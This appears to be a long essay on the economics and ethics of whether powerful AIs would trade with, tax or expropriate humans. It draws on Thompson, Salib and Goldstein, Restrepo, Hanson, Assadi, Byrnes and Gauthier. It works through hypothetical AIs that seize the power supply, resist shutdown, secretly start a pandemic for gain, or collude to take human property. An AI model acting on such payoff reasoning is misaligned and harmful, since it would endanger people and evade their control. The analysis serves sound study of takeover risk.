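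Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the same distinction with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers in exchange for vaccine formulas or electricity. If it is short of electricity, it does better to maintain the servers itself, because it uses less energy than people do, and it then has an incentive to seize the world's power supply. Greater capability could help here, since an AI that built working fusion reactors might then be short only of chips.

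Smith also assumes throughout that people own the AI and receive its profits, so his argument is mainly about wages in an economy that people still control. It does not show whether an AI that controlled its own resources would pay for human work or just take the results.

### Why a stronger party might leave something behind

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He then goes through four situations, removing people's protections one after another.

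In the first case, people can punish theft. The AI does better by stealing than by buying unless it is punished, so it buys if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if people lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 15 by punishing it, they let it go, and the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could therefore steal repeatedly by keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing.

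Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can respond to theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc and leaves people enough that they stay. This result holds only if people can move and the rivals don't collude.

In the third situation there is nowhere to go. One AI dominates, and Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocrats. A ruler who expects to stay has a stake in what the subjects will produce later, so he taxes them instead of stripping them bare. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, T what it gets each round by taxing, and s what it can still take each round after a seizure has left people with little reason to produce. (These letters have nothing to do with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above.)

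The sums work as they did for grim trigger. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while seizing is worth S once and s in every later round, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.**

The right-hand side is the extra the AI gets today by seizing. The left-hand side is the drop from S to s, discounted by one round. Thompson derives the same condition for the AI with rivals, where s is what remains after people have fled.

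If seizing everything yields 100, taxing yields 40 and the remnant yields 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. The next rows keep S at 100 and reduce what people produce:

| Tax per round (T) | Take per round after seizure (s) | Minimum δ | Average rounds left, counting this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 2 | 5 | none below 1 | – |

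When human output hardly matters, with T = 2 and s = 1, the AI prefers taxing only if it expects to stay in charge for about 99 more rounds on average. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be very patient, because it has backups and no natural lifespan. But if a round is a year, and a rival or a newer system has a 5 per cent chance each year of displacing the AI, δ is at most 0.95. A δ of 0.95 is high enough for the AI to prefer taxing in the first two rows of the table, but not in the third.

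In the last row, Thompson's assumption that T is larger than s does not hold. The AI can work the seized land and mines itself and get more from them than people ever paid in tax, so taxing isn't worthwhile however patient the AI is. Thompson rules this out by supposing that a superintelligence has better things to do than produce zinc, which is again an argument from comparative advantage. Mohseni expects AI to reach the last row eventually. The two authors disagree here about how useful people will be, not about the logic of taxation.

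Even where the condition holds, people may fare badly. The taxed humans in Thompson's model get nothing in return, so they are worse off than if the AI had never existed, though it would leave them enough to keep producing. Thompson extends the reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if that raised the slaves' output over time. He also warns that training AI to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers have proposed as a way to reduce power-seeking, could make a powerful AI more likely to seize what people have.

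#### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in the future. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on, which is not worth the trouble of stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay first and wait for delivery. People then deliver, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

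The AI pays in advance if the discounted value of the trade is at least what it would get by ignoring people. If trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring them is worth 40, it needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.8. If ignoring them is worth 49, it needs at least 0.98. The required δ also depends on how much human output adds.

The scheme protects only things that don't exist yet. An AI cannot steal next year's refined zinc, but it could take the ore, land and rivers that already exist. Everyone would also have to avoid storing a surplus, because anyone who did would invite a raid.

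Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The table suggests that it could also happen without any of these, if the AI no longer gains much from what people make. Thompson briefly discusses such a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might cause harm as a by-product, and that people might bribe it to stop. But if it needs nothing they have, it is unclear what they could offer.

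### Salib and Goldstein's model of trade under law

In Thompson's models the AI is already strong and people respond to it. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, start earlier, when either side could still win a conflict. Their AI has goals that people don't share, and under current law it is a company's property. The company has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has every reason to resist. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the AI's number first:

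| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack here means any attempt to disable the other side for good, which for people includes switching the AI off. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to try to disable it for good.

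Salib and Goldstein first try giving the AI a right not to be deleted. Whatever the AI gains from this right, people lose, so it works only if the payoffs happen to be right. The AI has to get more than 1,000 from obeying, and people have to keep more than 3,000, or people would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999.

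They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI and a human could then trade compute for a vaccine, and a court could make either side pay damages if it cheated. A court can enforce small contracts like this one, though not a treaty against all-out war, because the winner could abolish the court. Each small contract also creates new value. In the model, every completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so peace becomes the better choice for both.

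That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would just mean more rounds, but discounting also limits the total value of trade, however many rounds there are. Trades worth 3 each, continued forever, have a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which is 300 at δ = 0.99. To match 5,000, δ must be at least 0.9994. The payoffs are only illustrative, and trades worth 100 each would lower the required δ to 0.98. The size of each trade relative to the prize for attacking therefore matters a great deal, as it does in Thompson's condition.

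The model also favours peace by leaving past gains from trade out of an attacker's payoff. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned earlier by trading. In the appendix's three-round version, each trade gives both sides 4, and a successful attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total. Three trades add up to 12, so neither side attacks, even in the last round. But an attacker that kept the 8 from the first two rounds would finish with 18. The assumption is reasonable if war destroys everything that trade has built, but otherwise attacking in the last round pays more than trading. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their main model needs a game with no fixed end.

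Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the reform, because each side prefers peace only when it expects the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, as a costly signal that people intend to trade.

They add that war destroys resources that both sides could otherwise share. If fighting destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent from war. Both would do better with any settlement that gives each side more than that. A weaker party might get much less from a settlement. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 76 per cent from war and people can expect 4 per cent. Both would still gain from a settlement, but people might have to accept little more than 4 per cent.

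Salib and Goldstein cite research on trade between human groups as real-world support. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in earlier centuries have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies make it plausible that commerce discourages violence, but they don't test what happens when one side no longer needs the other's goods.

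#### The AIs the model leaves out

Salib and Goldstein restrict their claim to AIs of moderate power. They leave out weak systems, which people can control anyway, and systems so strong that they could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves and would gain nothing from trade. Legal rights would not change how the strongest systems treat people.

Salib and Goldstein define the middle range broadly. An AI has to be extraordinarily strong before it can ignore the damage it would suffer in a war, especially if people could wreck chip production as they lost. However, an AI might use its new rights to gain enough power to leave the middle range. Salib and Goldstein suggest making the rights conditional on duties, such as a ban on improving itself without human oversight. Another possible rule would stop AIs from getting better at jobs that people still do best, to keep AI dependent on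 people.

### What human work would be worth

All these arguments depend on human work staying valuable enough for trade to be worthwhile. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what human work would be worth if AI could do every job given enough compute, and compute kept growing.

In the example of the town and the AI, the town can do at most 200 repairs in its 100 hours. If the AI's operations grow until they need 10,000 repairs, the AI has to do at least 9,800 itself, and each repair the town does lets it make 2.5 more designs. If buyers compete for the town's labour, the price of a repair rises to 2.5 designs. The town then earns 5 designs an hour, the most it could hope for, and the AI gains nothing from the trade.

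Restrepo proves a general version. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy or food. People can supply only a fixed amount, so AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work alongside them. This is why complete specialisation, which many people associate with comparative advantage, doesn't happen. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods and sets the price. If all work is of this kind and people all have the same skill, total output becomes

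Y = A(Q + hH),

where Q is the amount of compute, H the amount of human labour, h the compute needed to replace one unit of that labour, and A the output from one unit of compute. Workers as a group earn AhH. The owners of compute earn AQ, which is what they would have produced with no workers at all.

Labour's share of income is hH/(Q + hH), which falls towards zero as Q grows. This is also the share of output that would be lost if people stopped working, so it corresponds to Mohseni's 1 − θ. The economists of trade and the pessimists about exchange therefore describe the same future. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare it to asking whether people would bother to trade with ants. In Restrepo's economy, people would receive a fair price for their work, but once Q is large, output would barely fall if they stopped.

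Some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, might stay entirely human, because the economy can grow without more of it. But wages for this work would still have a limit, because AI would take over the job once a worker cost more than the compute needed to replace them.

People need not become poor even if their work matters little to the economy. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because a group of workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they produced before. In an extension where AI also does science, better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and the output formula implies that wages would rise too, though more slowly than total income. The guarantee for wages fails if land and energy are scarce, because members of the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks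 the losses would be limited because AI would expand the supply of energy and because people own the land. Owning the land would protect people only if AI respected their ownership.

#### How far wages could fall first

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about wages during the transition. In their model, automation at first raises wages because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, wages fall because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. They reach their lowest point before full automation, when machines can do 10/11 of tasks (about 91 per cent).

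This is compatible with Restrepo's reassuring result. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation, so workers end up no worse off than in a world without machines, though they earn less than they did at the peak. Scarce minerals or land would make the decline worse.

Wages could instead rise forever if enough human tasks always remained too complex to automate. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests a long delay before full automation, because perceiving and handling physical objects may take far more compute than mathematics does. Human workers could then keep a positive share of income for a long time, but they would keep it permanently only if compute stopped growing or no amount of it could replace them.

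*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to a different bottleneck, the cost of having people check AI's work. Without enough checking, it argues, AI agents would produce work that looks useful but drains the economy's capital. Human owners therefore have a good reason to keep paying human checkers. That reason would matter much less to an AI with its own goals, which doesn't need to know whether people find its output useful.

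### How much AI depends on people now

Today's economy is far from Restrepo's limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo estimates human brainpower at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second per person. For eight billion people, the total is 800 to 800,000 times AI's capacity.

Closing that gap would take roughly 10 to 20 doublings. Korinek and Suh cite a doubling time of about two years for the performance of leading chips and about six months for the compute used in leading AI systems. At those rates, the doublings would take between 5 and 40 years, though neither rate measures growth in total capacity.

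Operations per second are a crude measure of how much AI depends on people. Korinek and Suh note that a sum that takes a computer one operation may take a brain the equivalent of billions, so AI can replace some workers with very little compute. The measure also doesn't show whether AI could replace its own worn-out chips without people.

People also still control the inputs. Salib and Goldstein point out in their 2026 article that humans own all the computers and that AI has no legal right to buy any. They consider the AI systems of that time weak enough for people to control. Kulveit and colleagues observed that labour still earns most of the national income in the United States, so the economy would collapse without workers.

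Smith now thinks the main danger is that data centres will take too much of the energy and land that people need to live. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he calls for laws to prevent this, though not necessarily the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

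## The view that law and reputation protect partners who are no longer useful

Trade protects people only while an AI wants something they make. Retired people mostly make nothing to sell, yet they keep their houses and savings. Robin Hanson thinks people could live the same way among far more capable AIs, with their property safe because everyone relies on the same law.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. Emigrants would want a place where people valued their skills, sold useful things cheaply and didn't rob them. Few would look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or check how its citizens had answered a survey about values. Retirees would care less whether people valued their skills, but just as much about being robbed. Hanson expects people to be like retirees once robots are vastly more capable, so he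 thinks what robots want will matter less than whether they respect property.

Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. An AI that wanted to cancel human titles to land would then have to weaken the rules that protect its own titles. If people had a separate legal system, AIs could abolish it with little harm to themselves.

Hanson also thinks law is easier to get right than values. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems built, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties.

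### What it costs to rob a useless partner

Suppose an AI could seize a retired person's property and gain G. The person makes nothing the AI wants and can't retaliate. But the AI also trades with m other agents, and its future trade with each of them is worth v to it today. If they all treat the seizure as a warning and stop trading with the AI, it loses mv. The seizure then brings the AI no net gain when mv is at least G.

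This condition doesn't include the person's output. In Mohseni's and Thompson's models, people lose their protection as their output stops mattering, but here they could produce nothing and still be safe.

The other agents may not find out, however, and some may not care if they do. Let p be the chance that they find out and q the fraction of them who would then stop trading. The AI holds back when

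**pqmv ≥ G.**

With G = 100, 40 trading partners and trade worth 5 with each, the results are:

| Chance of discovery (p) | Fraction who react (q) | Expected loss | Does seizing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 128 | No |
| 0.4 | 1 | 80 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 80 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A working court protects partners better than reputation alone. If it returns the property whenever the theft is discovered, the AI expects to keep only (1 − p)G. In the third row that is 60, which is less than the 80 it expects to lose, so the AI no longer expects to gain from seizing the property.

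In the last row, the other agents regard people as a separate class, and no amount of trade with those agents will deter the AI from robbing people. This could easily happen among agents who understand each other well. If they all know that the AI keeps its agreements only with partners it needs, they learn nothing new when it robs a useless one. They would also lose their own gains from trade if they refused to deal with the AI, so they need some reason to think they could be robbed next.

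### Who would fear being next?

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, assumes that human labour will become completely obsolete and that people will live on what they own. Assadi argues that AIs would still have a reason not to rob them, because doing so would weaken everyone's confidence in property and so threaten AIs too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

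In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could rob only those who do no useful work, which would keep any AI with a job safe. Assadi replied that an AI with a job will probably become obsolete too, once better ones arrive, and will then be in the same position as the humans. A rule that allows robbing those who aren't useful is therefore bad for an agent that expects to stop working.

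This fear is stronger the sooner the AI expects to become obsolete. Suppose it owns property worth 1,000 and could gain 100 by joining in taking what people own, but others would then one day take everything it has. With δ = 0.95 a year, a loss of 1,000 in 50 years counts as only about 77 today, so the AI joins in. If it expects to be obsolete in five years, the loss counts as about 774, so it refuses. Rapid AI progress would therefore strengthen this protection, as long as no single AI got far ahead of the rest.

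Assadi thinks that even AIs that never expect to become obsolete could fear a strike by the others. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60 per cent of all work and weaker ones doing 40 per cent, and pointed out that the top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be better suited to simple, repetitive jobs.

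#### Evidence from history

Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, seize all of it and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. When the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917, Russian industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

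Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people who were farming and running factories. The collapse shows what happens when a government robs producers, but it is much weaker evidence about robbing owners who produce nothing, which is the case that matters here. Filan made a similar point about Alaskans, who work and are much like other Americans.

The removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s is a closer parallel. The United States had made treaties with them, and by Assadi's account, breaking those treaties made other tribes less willing to negotiate and later wars more costly. The prospect of these consequences didn't stop the government. In Tasmania, where settlers and the native population shared no legal system, the settlers killed or removed almost all of the native people. Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to respect human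 property if they develop within human institutions than if a separate, powerful AI society encounters people all at once.

Animals are a harder case for this view, because people kill pigs without worrying, as Filan noted, that AIs might one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs can't understand a trade or keep their side of one, and that most people have never thought about being judged by a more capable successor, while every AI will know that better AIs are coming. Someone selling ice cream on a beach can't understand Amazon's contracts either, and Amazon doesn't seize the stall. But the ice cream seller and Amazon's managers are all people, living under a government that would punish the theft.

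Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else, since alarming the others would no longer put it at risk. In early 2026, Assadi put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. The argument would also fail if AIs could easily switch to a system that protected only AIs. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights makes that switch more likely, because it gives them a common grievance against people.

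### Gossip among language models

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether reputation can keep self-interested language models cooperating when nobody can return a favour. They used the donation game, in which each round pairs the agents at random and one of each pair, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Donors and recipients switch roles in the next round, and no pair meets twice. A donor therefore gains from helping only if its later partners hear that it helped and treat it better as a result. Biologists and game theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

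Suppose everyone helps agents with a clean record, and word of every refusal spreads. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the one after, and so on:

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses to help gets nothing from then on. Helping is at least as good for the donor as refusing when δ ≥ c/b, so if the donor gives up 1 to provide help worth 5, a δ of 0.2 is enough.

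If the agents know which round is last, the arrangement breaks down by backward induction, as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does. The last donor will refuse to help no matter what the others have done, so earlier donors gain nothing by helping either. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal refusal is then the only equilibrium in which every agent's plan remains its best choice at each point in the game, even if every agent can see everything the others do.

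For the experiment, they told eight language models to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, set δ at 0.99 and ran each condition five times. In the gossip condition, each recipient posted a public message about its donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. These are the shares of decisions in which donors helped when the instructions described a game without end:

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
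|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

The effect is large, although the three lowest figures with gossip varied a lot between runs. The instructions described the game as endless, but the scores imply that each agent acted as donor just four times. When the instructions gave a last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, as the proof predicts, while some of the chat models kept helping.

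Gossip also remained fairly effective against bad actors. The other agents helped a persistent defector less and less as reports about it spread. When two agents always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models still earned more than the pair.

These results are less encouraging for people who are no longer useful, because every recipient in the experiment was about to become a donor. Communities can also have rules about whom it is acceptable to refuse. Zhu and colleagues describe reputation systems in which helping a known defector damages the helper's reputation. AIs could equally adopt a rule under which refusing to help a human doesn't damage an AI's reputation, and go on cooperating among themselves.

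### Breaches that go unnoticed

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett supports letting AIs own property and make contracts, a proposal he takes from Salib and Goldstein. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. It would do better to obey the law if theft could get it switched off and it could legally earn money and buy paperclips.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a selfish AI will look for ways around any legal limit. In his example, an AI would double its wealth if the people it had a contract with died, and it could secretly start a pandemic with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so it would go ahead. With these payoffs, the law would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above half.

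Barnett answered that antisocial strategies usually fail, because societies change the rules when one starts to work. For instance, students began cheating with ChatGPT, and schools may respond by supervising written work. In the terms used above, society raises p. This is a good answer for offences that people can survive and learn from, but they might not get the chance to learn from a pandemic. The answer also assumes that rule-makers want to protect the victims.

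Byrnes doubts that people have tested how much they could gain from crime. He argues that most people never work out how to get away with theft or murder, because they don't consider committing either. The low crime rate may therefore reflect human motives more than the strength of the law.

### Owning property in an AI economy

Even if AIs obeyed the law perfectly, people could lose control of the economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government at a time when factories and railways needed huge investment. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, in many countries without any violence.

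Most of the growth went to new firms in new industries, which landowners found hard to judge or buy into. Some industrialists started with a small loan for one factory and paid for the next out of profits, so outside investors never owned much of their companies. Those who did invest had little control over the managers, who knew far more about the business. According to the essay, all these difficulties will probably be worse when AIs found and manage the companies.

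Small losses also add up. If 1 per cent of the economy's value passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners have 37 per cent left after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. In the essay's view, the original owners keep less than half in each round, which would leave them with at most about 0.1 per cent after ten rounds.

The essay concedes that people could still be much richer than they are now. In a later reply under his own post, Barnett compares this outcome to immigration, which can reduce natives' share of power while making them better off. He objects only if people lose power by force.

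People might even be safer as their share of the economy shrinks. If the AI economy grows much faster than human property does, then what an AI risks by robbing people (mv) grows faster than what it gains (G). Land and energy could be exceptions. If AIs can't easily make more of either, both may become more valuable as the AI economy grows, which would increase the temptation to take them from human owners.

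### Who enforces the law?

The calculation so far assumes that other agents would punish a breach. Byrnes asks why they would, once people can no longer do it themselves. He estimates that about 1 per cent of people don't care about social norms for their own sake. The other 99 per cent feel that the rules are right and will punish offenders even when doing so is against their own interests, so it is comparatively easy to keep most police officers, judges and soldiers honest. If nearly every agent cared only about itself, the agents enforcing the rules might also steal.

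Barnett thinks Byrnes underrates culture. In Barnett's view, people adopted contract law and banks by trial and error because they worked, rather than being born with them, and rational AIs facing similar problems should adopt similar rules. Assadi adds that many hunter-gatherers oblige a successful hunter to share the kill, so respect for private property can't be a simple instinct.

This makes it likely that AIs would have property law, but it doesn't explain why the law would cover people. Byrnes points out that the AIs could all gain by agreeing to take what people own and share it among themselves. If every trading partner takes part, none is left to punish the robbery, and m in the condition above falls to zero.

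Another participant in the discussion objected that companies and states are ruthless too, and institutions mostly restrain them. Byrnes replied that companies also capture their regulators and have sold cigarettes and leaded petrol. Byrnes added that the people who run companies need breathable air, but AIs don't, and that many copies of one AI could coordinate far better than any group of firms. Assadi disputes the last point, arguing that perfectly rational agents can still fail to agree because they hide information or can't bind themselves to a promise, and that neural networks are too opaque for AIs to solve these problems by reading each other's code.

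Barnett also answers that AIs will have less reason to harm people as harming them gets easier. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to attack them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, their opponents would have a reason. Unlike wild animals, people can also negotiate and organise, and they might enhance their own abilities enough to remain part of the economy.

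The comparison works when the weaker group has nothing the stronger one wants, but the Tasmanians had land. Barnett accepts that AIs might extort things from people, but expects them to create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, with at least a comfortable retirement. He says he has not fully defended this claim. A richer economy doesn't establish it, because extortion can leave people no better off than if bargaining failed, which may be much worse than if they had never dealt with AIs.

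The law would also have to last for a very long time as AIs experience it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of "ems", computer emulations of human brains that run much faster than the originals. He suggests that ems might be reluctant to rob ordinary humans if both relied on the same legal and financial systems. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent, because roughly 100 generations would pass in a year (Econlib, 2016). Hanson replied that he had never meant to offer so much reassurance, and that the age of em might last only a year or two. For the risk to be 1 per cent a year, each generation's chance would have to be about 0.01 per cent.

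## The view that cooperation can rest on care or character

Trade and law protect a weaker party by ensuring that a stronger one would lose by mistreating it. If people had nothing to sell to an AI and couldn't harm it, and nobody would punish it for robbing them, only the AI's own motives could protect them. It might care about people for their own sake, or its character might lead it to keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. Philosophers debated both possibilities long before computers existed.

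### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who lived among people and could reason, but were too weak to resist people or make them suffer for any wrong. Hume thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted.

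Hume's reason was that justice exists only because it is useful. Rules about property help people who are somewhat selfish and somewhat short of goods to live together. They would be pointless if everyone had more than enough, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, as close families nearly do. They would also be pointless between people and the powerless creatures, since people would lose nothing by breaking them.

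*Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures can still obey, give up possessions and resent their position, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights.

If AI systems became strong enough, people would be in the place of Hume's creatures, with only the AIs' compassion to protect them. Hume's examples suggest that compassion is unreliable. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to abandon justice and even humanity. His other example suggests that affection can still protect a weak group if it divides the strong one. He thought men acting together were strong enough to stop women from sharing their rights, but that women could usually win a share by charming individual men into breaking with the rest.

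#### The sensible knave

Later in the *Enquiry*, Hume discusses a "sensible knave", who is honest as a rule but cheats whenever cheating pays and does no noticeable damage to society. If the mill's agent sent good flour all year and cheap flour on the last day, it would be acting like the knave.

Hume admitted that he would struggle to persuade such a person, but replied that honest people find treachery too repugnant for any profit to make up for it. He added that knaves tend to give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputation. He thought that even those who are never caught give up their peace of mind for trinkets, when nobody needs much to live well.

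Hume's point about temptation depends on human weakness, which a careful AI might not share. His other points apply only to someone who already dislikes treachery or has modest wants. He doesn't show that intelligence alone makes an agent honest, so we can't assume that a more capable AI will be more trustworthy. It would need the right motives, strong enough to outweigh what it could gain by cheating.

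### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the knave without assuming that anyone cares about anyone else. He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if it expects its partner to do so too, even when it could gain by cheating. It defects against other partners.

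Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains that the argument rests on two assumptions: that agents can change how they make decisions, and that others have a reasonably good chance of telling which kind of agent they are. Under these assumptions, constrained maximisers get opportunities to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss.

We can write Gauthier's condition with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier. Suppose a fraction f of all agents are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability a. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it wrongly trusts it with probability e, and the other agent takes advantage. Otherwise both defect and get P. A constrained maximiser can then expect

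P + fa(R − P) − (1 − f)e(P − S),

and a straightforward maximiser can expect

P + fe(T − P).

Being a constrained maximiser pays when the first total is larger, which gives

**a/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − f)/f] × (P − S)/(R − P).**

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half of all agents constrained, a/e has to be above 2.5 for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. If a is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and a constrained maximiser can expect 1.7 per meeting while a straightforward one can expect 1.4. If e rises to 0.4, the constrained maximiser can expect only 1.6 and the straightforward one 1.8. If only one agent in ten is constrained, a/e has to be above 6.5, because trustworthy partners are rare and constrained maximisers still lose as much from each mistake.

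The discount factor δ does not appear in this condition. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other cooperate even in the last round, so the backward induction argument, which starts from defection in that round, fails. If such agents existed and could identify one another, knowing when the game ends would not stop them from cooperating.

But an agent would gain even more by looking like a constrained maximiser without being one, so the case for being one depends on how hard the disposition is to fake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single agent joining a population that follows fixed rules. If the others are also choosing what kind of agent to be, the newcomer can't treat f as given.

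#### Holding out for fair terms

Gauthier also wanted agents to refuse unfair bargains. Koons discusses an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman, who pointed out that an agent willing to accept unfair terms has more partners to choose from. When others refuse such terms, they discourage exploiters, and the willing agent benefits from this without giving up any bargains itself.

Koons shows that this can be a prisoner's dilemma in its own right. In one version, two agents get 2 each if both insist on fairness and 1 each if neither does. If only one gives in, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Koons's solution is to deal only with agents who insist on fair terms and who apply this same rule to their own partners. Once nearly everyone follows the rule, an agent that gives in loses its fair-minded partners. But a society in which everyone accepts unfair terms is also stable, so even agents with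 something to offer can end up with unfair terms.

### Partners with nothing to offer

Gauthier's condition becomes harder to meet as the gain from cooperation, R − P, shrinks. If R falls from 3 to 1.2 and half of all agents are constrained, a/e has to be above 25 instead of 2.5. With a at 0.8, the condition holds only if agents misjudge straightforward maximisers less than about 3 per cent of the time. When R equals P, no level of accuracy is enough to meet the condition.

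An agent with this kind of character can therefore still cooperate in a last round, but its character doesn't help a partner it no longer needs. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial arrangements, and it can't make one with someone who has nothing to contribute. It might still honour an earlier promise to people, but they would have to get that promise while it still needed them.

Gauthier accepted this consequence. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. As Koons notes, Gauthier measures gains from a starting point without coercion, which is close to the no-interaction baseline. A strong party therefore can't count what it could get by threats as its own when bargaining. But Gauthier thought this limit made sense only between parties who expect to cooperate, so it doesn't protect the powerless.

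Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, points out that Gauthier's definition does not require constrained maximisers to keep the benefits of cooperation from outsiders. They may share them if they want to, but the theory gives them no reason to.

#### Critics of justice as mutual advantage

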